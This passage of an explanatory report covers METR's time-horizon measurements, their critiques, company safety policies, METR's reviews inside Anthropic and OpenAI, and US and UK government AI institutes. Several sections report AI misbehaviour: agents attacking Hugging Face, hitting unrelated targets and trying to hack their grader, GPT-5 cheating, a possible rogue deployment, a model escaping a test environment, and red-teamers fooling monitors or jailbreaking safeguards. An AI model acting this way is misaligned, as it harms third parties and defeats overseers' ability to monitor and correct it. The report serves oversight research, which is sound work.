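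Kinniment and colleagues also added open-ended tasks whose results software cannot check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use. METR staff graded the designs and judged none of them useful, though Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", an improvement on models a year earlier, which were "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

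These results matter because METR wants to know when AI could take over AI research. A model that writes excellent code still needs people to choose what to work on, and may speed up research less than its time horizon suggests. But METR has only a few open-ended tasks, and they provide little evidence of how long people will keep this advantage.

### Disputes about the numbers

The newest models' horizons depend mostly on the longest tasks, and METR has few of those. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, but METR put its horizon at 59 minutes because the model solved none of the tasks that take two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. METR has since increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more to 31,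 but by January 2026 it had timed people on only five of them. Most of the human times in the November update are also estimates.

Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the time horizons much more than their growth rate. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in those estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

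METR also leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length. In the 2025 paper, people succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failures, the horizons rose by 28–47%. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger people. If so, it underestimated how long those tasks normally take, and real growth is faster than the graph shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

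Equal steps on the scale may not be equal amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard METR's 228 tasks are for AI. They found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, while difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their finding mainly affects comparisons between models from 2023 and 2024, since the best models' time horizons are now far above 30 minutes.

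A more serious concern is that the tasks may not resemble real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear answers, and most involve software. METR (2026) reported that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa and colleagues found that models do worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with a changing environment, though performance on these was improving at a similar rate.

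The people METR timed also knew little about the projects they were working on. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers to fix real problems in METR's own software. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. It also rejects the idea that a model with an eight-hour horizon could do a day of an experienced employee's work.

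In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the graph with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI's performance on their own staff's work. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The difference between contractors and experienced staff could explain much of this gap. If the companies measured tasks by how long their own staff would need, a factor of 5 to 18 would be normal. Messier work and errors in the extrapolation might explain the remaining factor of about 2 to 8.

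Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations had predicted. A fixed difference between contractors and staff cannot explain the slower growth. This is the best evidence so far that the graph overstates progress on real work, although it covers only four months at one company.

Other critics think METR has underestimated the models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that METR did not test them in Claude Code or Codex, where many programmers use them. But METR had already published a study of time horizons with both tools in February 2026, and it lists them among the set-ups it can choose for an evaluation.

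### The trial with experienced programmers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report a randomized trial they ran for METR to test whether AI helps people at work, which is a different question from whether a model can finish a task alone. They paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. The programmers listed real jobs, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that job. The 246 jobs took two hours on average. Most of the AI help came from the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

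The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Even afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%. Economists had predicted savings of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings, and found evidence that five of them contributed. They did not conclude that AI was useless for other programmers or other kinds of work.

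The slowdown is consistent with the time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks that took a contractor about an hour. The programmers' tasks took about twice as long, even for people who knew the code very well, and the results had to satisfy demanding reviewers. The programmers' mistaken belief that they had saved time may be the more lasting finding, because AI companies often ask their own staff how much AI speeds them up.

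METR repeated the study with newer models. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says that these probably do speed developers up materially, but that the method had become unreliable. Some programmers declined to take part, or held back certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to risk doing it without AI. The remaining tasks were probably ones where AI helped less, so the raw data understated the speedup. Many programmers were also running AI agents on several tasks at once, which made the time spent on any one task hard to interpret. The 19% figure describes the tools of early 2025 and is out of date.

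### From measurements to company promises

METR's graph has reached far more people than most safety research. A Google DeepMind engineer quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* called it "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". Nguyen and Fithian think it helped start the campaign to slow AI down, whose supporters include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. Forecasters also rely on it, and it may have encouraged investment in AI.

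In September 2023, while still part of ARC, Barnes's team proposed that companies adopt what it called responsible scaling policies, known more generally as frontier safety policies. Under such a policy, a company names in advance the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, tests for them regularly, and promises to add safeguards or stop when a model reaches them. Barnes told Filan that one possible threshold was whether a model could improve the efficiency of running AI models as much as a top engineer could in a day. Such a model might speed up the development of its successors, so its developer would need serious protections before going further.

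Anthropic published the first such policy that month and thanked the team for its help. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that May, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish similar policies.

Lawmakers then took up the idea. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines if they do not follow it. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to write such a framework. METR gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. But California lets companies choose their own thresholds, so a company can comply with the law even if its framework is weak.

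The policies affected how companies released some models in 2025. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to a new model because its knowledge might help someone build weapons. The companies had not proved that these models were dangerous, but they could not rule it out. The policies' thresholds in these cases concerned weapons, while METR mostly measures autonomous work, but the companies did roughly what METR had proposed. They might have added some of these safeguards anyway, since a chatbot that helped with a biological attack would be a disaster for its maker.

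Anthropic's 2023 policy, which METR helped write, committed the company to pause training if its models' capabilities got ahead of its safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic, the largest lab spun out of OpenAI, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that such commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. A threshold that a company can remove when competitors pull ahead gives little protection in a race, when it is needed most.

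Anthropic still has thresholds, including one for the speed of AI progress. Under the version that took effect in July 2026, which Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes its models improving, or expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After reading it, Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already, while the company had written only that it "may imminently" do so. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

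Outsiders cannot settle this disagreement by testing public models, because the threshold depends on how fast research is moving inside the company. METR needed Anthropic's internal data to assess it, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

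## METR's work inside AI companies and its independence

METR was able to examine Anthropic's internal data because METR's work has expanded. It began by testing models that a company had finished or was about to release. It now also examines how companies use unreleased models and whether the evidence supports what they publish about safety. This gives METR a better chance of finding a danger early, but makes it depend on the goodwill of the companies it examines.

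### From testing models to examining companies

In its early days, METR described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots and said they should not count as audits. Testing a model just before release also comes late, because the company's staff may already have used it for months. In a January 2025 note listed in its *Updates*, METR argued that such tests are not an adequate way to manage the risk.

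A tester also can't always tell whether the results are genuine, since a capable model might do badly on purpose. When METR tested GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning. METR reported that the review found many cases of cheating, but that GPT-5 was probably not holding back deliberately. METR also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading, though it had to rely on OpenAI to answer accurately.

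METR then began to review the companies' own arguments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what was withheld from the public. METR warned that its methods would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review. In a similar review for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly.

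| Published | Company | What METR examined |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic | Its report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Its report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | The systems that monitor its internal AI agents |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Its February claims about AI automating research |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | The risk from AI agents used inside the companies |
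| August 2026 | OpenAI | The behavior of the agents that attacked Hugging Face |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Its August claims about misaligned models in high-stakes settings |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | The systems that monitor its internal AI agents |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | The speed of its AI progress, and its August claims about automated research |

Six of these nine projects concern Anthropic alone, while Google and Meta appear only in the joint assessment. METR can do this work only at companies that give it access, so the most open companies get the most scrutiny, whether or not they are the most dangerous. METR still tests models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

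### AI agents inside four companies

The joint assessment was a pilot that ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* considers the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. It focuses on agents that the companies use internally. These agents matter because a company's staff can use its newest models before anyone else, and may give them access to valuable systems.

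METR concluded that AI models had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments at all four companies, according to Wiblin, who covered the report in a video. A model might do this to get more computing power for goals of its own. But the models were still too bad at key parts of the process to cause meaningful damage. METR therefore did not think a rogue deployment could withstand a serious effort to find it and shut it down.

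Some of the evidence came from David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks at Anthropic testing its monitoring software by playing the part of a misbehaving AI model. METR (2026) reports that he disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but that they would have caught him almost immediately if they could also have read his notes. METR thought that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors, because an AI agent does much of its planning in text that monitors can read. This is reassuring only while models plan in readable text and someone checks it.

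In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, ran a three-week test of this kind at OpenAI and also found several new vulnerabilities. Finding vulnerabilities is probably the most direct way METR's work inside companies lowers risk, since a company can fix them without waiting for a law or an agreement with its rivals.

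The companies apparently removed little that mattered from the Frontier Risk Report. METR wrote that, except where noted, the redacted information was not important to its conclusions. A bigger problem was that the findings quickly became outdated. METR assessed the companies in late winter and published the report in May, and in July agents at one of the four companies attacked another business.

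### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. On July 28 METR published a note on how outsiders could investigate such incidents, covering the questions to answer, the access investigators might need and how they should share their findings. On August 26 METR published its own investigation of the attack.

METR examined how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cites the investigation when he describes them as a "fanatically devoted collective". In his account, they attacked targets unrelated to their task without being asked, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the system that graded them. The attempt to hack the grader matters beyond this incident because agents that care about their score have a reason to look for the grader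 in any task that has one.

The incident helped persuade Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI development should slow down. The attack did little economic damage, but he thinks a group of more capable agents that were no better aligned could have caused a catastrophe. Amodei has an interest in drawing attention to a rival's failure, though he writes that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. At the end of September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the attack.

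OpenAI released its own report on the attack, so the public would have learned of it without METR. METR's investigation added an account of the agents' behavior from people outside the company responsible. But the investigation came after the damage, and METR called it "brief".

### What METR made of Anthropic's February report

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR replied in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

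Much of the report's argument rested on an internal Anthropic survey about how staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR's 2025 trial had shown how badly people judge AI's effect on their own work, since the programmers in it thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR also objected that the report covered only full automation. AI might speed up research enough to be dangerous while people still did part of the work.

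METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of what had happened since Anthropic released Opus 4.6. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not do research and development in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported it automating that work in any of them.

METR also wrote a second review of the changes it expected Anthropic to make, but advised readers to use the first, which covers the report as METR originally received it. This kept later corrections from hiding the original mistakes. METR published its criticism about three months after the report, when customers were already using Opus 4.6. That was too late to affect the decision to release the model, though the review could still improve Anthropic's next argument.

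The report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal test results and monitoring for signs of faster research. Anthropic had shared some of this evidence with METR for other projects, but METR did not assess whether the company was right to leave it out of the public version.

### The study of how fast Anthropic is moving

METR's most ambitious project inside a company tried to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic invited the researchers while preparing to go public, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR worked there from August 12 to October 29 with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's summary,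 *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR does the analysis, and it falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated, in which case 1.9 is too high, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

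METR combined the index with its other evidence and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times that rate. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, so it leaves out much of the judgment that research requires.

METR's access to unreleased models provided evidence about the pace of AI progress that outsiders would have had trouble getting any other way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Including internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

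METR also guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

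METR's staff do not seem to have been looking for this result. Mowshowitz writes that the team had not expected much acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, now on its technical staff, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. His colleague Kwa (2026) had come closer in July, when he considered Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, and Kwa had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. But on standard economic assumptions, every model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could get done. Others at METR disagreed, and METR said so when it published his note.

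### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report on the speed of the company's progress. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but not most of its best evidence for them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Mowshowitz, the removed material included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

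METR could still say that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended heavily on what was missing. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are but cannot check METR's reasoning there. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what it meant. Another expert with the same data might have reached a different conclusion.

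Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. Details of how a company uses AI to speed up its research could help its competitors do the same, and publishing them might intensify the race between AI companies. But the same reason would justify hiding almost any good evidence of rapid progress, which is the evidence the public most needs. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can tell whether Anthropic removed more than it had to.

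METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report shows some of what redactions can hide. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

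In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But it thinks those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which Anthropic said in November it had met. The figure of "less than two" was accurate for the central estimate, but it made Anthropic sound further from that threshold than it was. Without METR's access to the private version of the report, the public could not have known how small the margin was.

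### Embedded evaluators

Both reports were one-time projects. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September while METR was still collecting data, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of embedded evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access close to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its models and training methods are likely to produce aligned AI. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

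Amodei wants these evaluators partly so that frontier companies will agree to slow down. A company has little reason to slow down if its rivals might secretly carry on. Evaluators inside each company could help reduce this pressure to race by confirming that the company was keeping its promise, which tests of finished models cannot do. This would require evaluators in every company that matters, and Amodei committed only his own. But according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), American companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

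Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started to give a METR team this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. They can use about the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

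Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, according to Dmytro Sizov (2026) in the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about how it builds its models. METR may describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

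The new terms are a clear improvement on paper over those of the acceleration study, which let Anthropic remove anything that was not public, but they may make less difference in practice. Anthropic says that information about computing power and training is too commercially sensitive to publish, and a study of how fast the company is moving needs that kind of information. METR's first reports under the new terms will show how narrow the categories are.

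Besides METR, Anthropic works with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and it was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that access matters, but so do evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests. METR's tests of monitoring systems depend a lot on the ingenuity of one or two people, so another team might find different weaknesses or miss some that METR found.

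Giving outsiders deep access also creates a security risk, because attackers who want a company's secrets can target the evaluator instead. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models, and that someone had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes no sensitive information leaked in either case.

### How independent METR is

No law obliges Anthropic to maintain the access it announced in September, which Fortune reported soon afterward under the headline *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges gives the lack of a legal obligation as one reason for doubt, along with METR's small staff, the free tokens it accepts from AI companies, its social ties and the history of its funding.

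METR is small next to the companies it examines. It lists 27 technical staff, who also have to run its other research. Neither six of them nor 2.5 can follow everything that happens in a company where AI agents do much of the work. Money limits METR less than it used to, because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR has said in the past that companies' reluctance to share information held it back more than its own limited capacity did. That fits the acceleration study, in which a small team found plenty of evidence but could not publish most of it.

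Concerns about METR's free use of AI companies' models are harder to dismiss. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant" free tokens, which let it run their models without paying, for its evaluations, research and engineering. At Anthropic it used them mostly to analyze data. METR's funding statement doesn't give their value, so readers can't judge how much it would cost to replace them. METR could presumably buy some of what it needs, but it can't use an unreleased model without the developer's consent. Anthropic says that evaluators should not be financially or operationally dependent on the company they evaluate. METR meets the financial part fairly well, but no outside evaluator that needs a company's unreleased models can fully meet the operational part.

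METR's donors include the Audacious Project (a funding programme housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. The European AI Office also pays METR for technical assistance. METR cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

In 2022, the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to ARC, which then included Barnes's team. Holden Karnofsky, then the foundation's co-chief executive, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and Dario Amodei's sister. This does not show that anyone influenced METR's work, and METR's budget is now many times larger. But a ban on donations from a company's employees does not cover donors with other ties to the company.

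Social ties are the hardest of Gyges's concerns to check. Barnes used to work at OpenAI, and people who understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them have often worked with people who build them. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR commits to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports on companies. Readers can learn about a friendship or a former job from these disclosures, but they can't tell from them whether a reviewer was lenient.

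METR's published statements about Anthropic are better evidence of its independence. METR said that the company's February report did not support its own conclusion, and that the August report might have missed a threshold the company had already crossed. It also said that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence from the acceleration study. An organization trying mainly to please Anthropic would have avoided saying these things, particularly just before the company sold shares to the public.

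However, METR accepted Anthropic's view in both cases that the risk from its current models was low. METR was probably right, but this means it has never concluded in its reviews of automated research that a model is too dangerous to keep using, which would be the most damaging finding for Anthropic. Nobody yet knows whether METR would publish that finding under pressure, or whether Anthropic would let METR keep working inside the company afterwards.

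The risk that Anthropic will revoke METR's access is therefore the strongest of Gyges's objections. Because of competition, Anthropic has already dropped its promises to pause, and it could drop its promise of access for the same reason. It could also give more of the work to another evaluator if it found METR too critical. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers this autumn could make employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

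Ending METR's access would at least embarrass Anthropic, because Amodei has publicly praised the arrangement. He has also suggested making it harder to end. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for a law on frontier AI. Such a law could stop AI companies from removing evaluators whose findings they dislike, much as banks cannot remove their supervisors for that reason.

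Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, can also request an outside review of the company's risk reports, without depending on its executives. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says the Trust did not do so for the August report and thinks it should next time. METR can tell the public that important evidence exists, but it cannot make a company release it. Mowshowitz also supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows about the speed of its research.

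## Former OpenAI staff in the US and UK government institutes

Former OpenAI researchers have worked at US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI, government institutes that test AI models. Like METR, the institutes test models with the companies' permission and lack Congress's power to subpoena evidence, but they belong to governments that can act on the results.

Both governments set up their institutes in November 2023. By April 2024, the US institute employed Christiano and the UK institute employed Irving, both of whom had run alignment work at OpenAI. Because the institutes would have existed without them, the two researchers' effect on risk depends on how much they improved the testing and the advice to officials, and on whether anyone acted on that work.

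### What a government AI institute does

An institute first agrees with a company on access to a model, ideally some weeks before release. Its staff give the model tasks relevant to national security, such as breaking into computer systems or planning a biological experiment. They also attack the company's safeguards, for instance by looking for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer questions it should refuse. They brief officials and tell the company what they found so that it can fix weaknesses before or soon after release.

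Government testers have an advantage over METR in some of these areas. Judging whether a model's advice about a pathogen would help an attacker can require classified information, which nonprofits seldom have.

But neither institute can make a company submit a model or stop it from releasing one. The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* points out that CAISI relies on the goodwill of the companies it examines. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI's staff, and UK AISI also lacks direct regulatory powers. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with US car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards.

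### Christiano's appointment

The Commerce Department made Christiano head of AI safety at US AISI in April 2024. His job was to design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for capabilities that could threaten national security, and to advise on reducing those risks, according to the department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The department listed among his qualifications the testing project he had launched at ARC, which had by then become METR.

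In March 2024 VentureBeat, citing anonymous sources, reported that some staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the institute, had threatened to resign if he got the job. They feared that his ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on preventing AI catastrophes, would compromise NIST's objectivity. The department appointed him anyway, and in its public reply Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called the new executives "the best in their fields".

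The staff had a point, because whoever designs the tests decides which dangers the government looks for. But the tests the institute published in Christiano's first year mostly covered hacking, biology and programming, which security officials with no interest in effective altruism also wanted to measure.

Christiano would also be testing the models of a company he had worked for. He wrote in a comment on his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* that he held no OpenAI equity when he joined NIST. He had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement. Another commenter cited a summary saying that the agreement barred people from criticizing the company or interfering with its business relationships, but Christiano disputes the summary's legal and practical analysis.

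He had been one of the most widely read writers on alignment, and his government job reduced his part in the public debate. A commenter on the same post recalls that he largely stopped writing on the field's main forum around the time he joined the government, and another asks whose posts to read instead.

### The agreements of 2024 and the first joint tests

In August 2024, US AISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. It ran its first two pre-release tests jointly with UK AISI.

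The institutes first tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published their results in November 2024. The tests covered biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards. The American testers found that Claude solved 32.5% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for OpenAI's o1-preview. They also got past the safeguards in most cases, using jailbreaks that were already public. In December the institutes reported on OpenAI's o1, which they had tested on hacking, biology and software. It solved 45% of the hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best of the other models.

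Both reports came out after the companies had released the models, and neither included a verdict on whether release was safe. Officials learned from the scores roughly how fast hacking ability was growing. The jailbreaks were probably more useful to Anthropic, since they were specific problems it could work on fixing.

### A new name and mission

When the Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", according to The Daily Signal. He said CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping commercial AI secure. In its AI Action Plan, published the following month, the administration also told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

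CAISI's technical work changed less than its language. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it had kept testing frontier models as it had under President Biden. In the clearest example of its usefulness, OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, just after the renaming. Someone who combined the flaws with another attack could take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The flaws were ordinary computer security problems and had little to do with loss of control, but the case shows that voluntary testing can change a product when the company wants to fix it.

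### The removal of Collin Burns

The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct CAISI in April 2026, but he lost the post within days. There are two accounts of why.

The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. The Next Web writes that the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to the company. The Commerce Department told The Daily Signal that it thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and decided "to move in a different direction" while he was still joining. It instead picked Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

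These accounts are compatible. The department did choose someone else, but it did not say why it had changed its mind in less than a week. The Post's explanation fits the timing, since Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. Officials were also alarmed by the hacking ability of Anthropic's new Mythos Preview model.

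Burns would have had a conflict of interest in testing Anthropic's models, but CAISI could have kept him out of those tests. Few people know how to evaluate frontier models, and many of them learned at a frontier company. If having worked for Anthropic disqualifies someone from running CAISI, the government loses a large share of the qualified candidates whenever it quarrels with the company. Christiano has served in government under both administrations, so a background at OpenAI alone evidently wasn't disqualifying.

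### The halt to publication

In May 2026 the Commerce Department deleted a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explaining why. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The Wall Street Journal had reported on June 9 that the White House was reining in the center because of growing concern about national security.

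CAISI seems to have stopped publishing its own evaluations, with at least one exception. In July, CAISI and UK AISI published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking, according to a letter to Lutnick from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026). Khanna adds that the model escaped from a test environment the next month and reached the open internet. He also complains that CAISI no longer publishes findings about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the president's AI Action Plan tells it to publish them as appropriate. In November, ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

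There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because details of what a model can hack, and how to get it to do so, could help attackers. But the administration stopped much more than the release of such details. In a letter, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and said that CAISI had used its reports to warn businesses about security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models.

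The administration also gave some of the most sensitive work to other agencies. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The agencies also decide which models are advanced enough to be "covered", and the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The order calls for companies to voluntarily submit new models 30 days before release, which is more time than many pre-release tests have had.

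CAISI still tests unreleased models for hacking ability and other threats to national security, and Transformer mentions reports that the center will have a "crucial" role in the new voluntary standards. But it now publishes fewer results, so outsiders can no longer judge how good its tests are, and the public loses a source of information about models that is independent of what developers choose to disclose.

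### The June action against Anthropic

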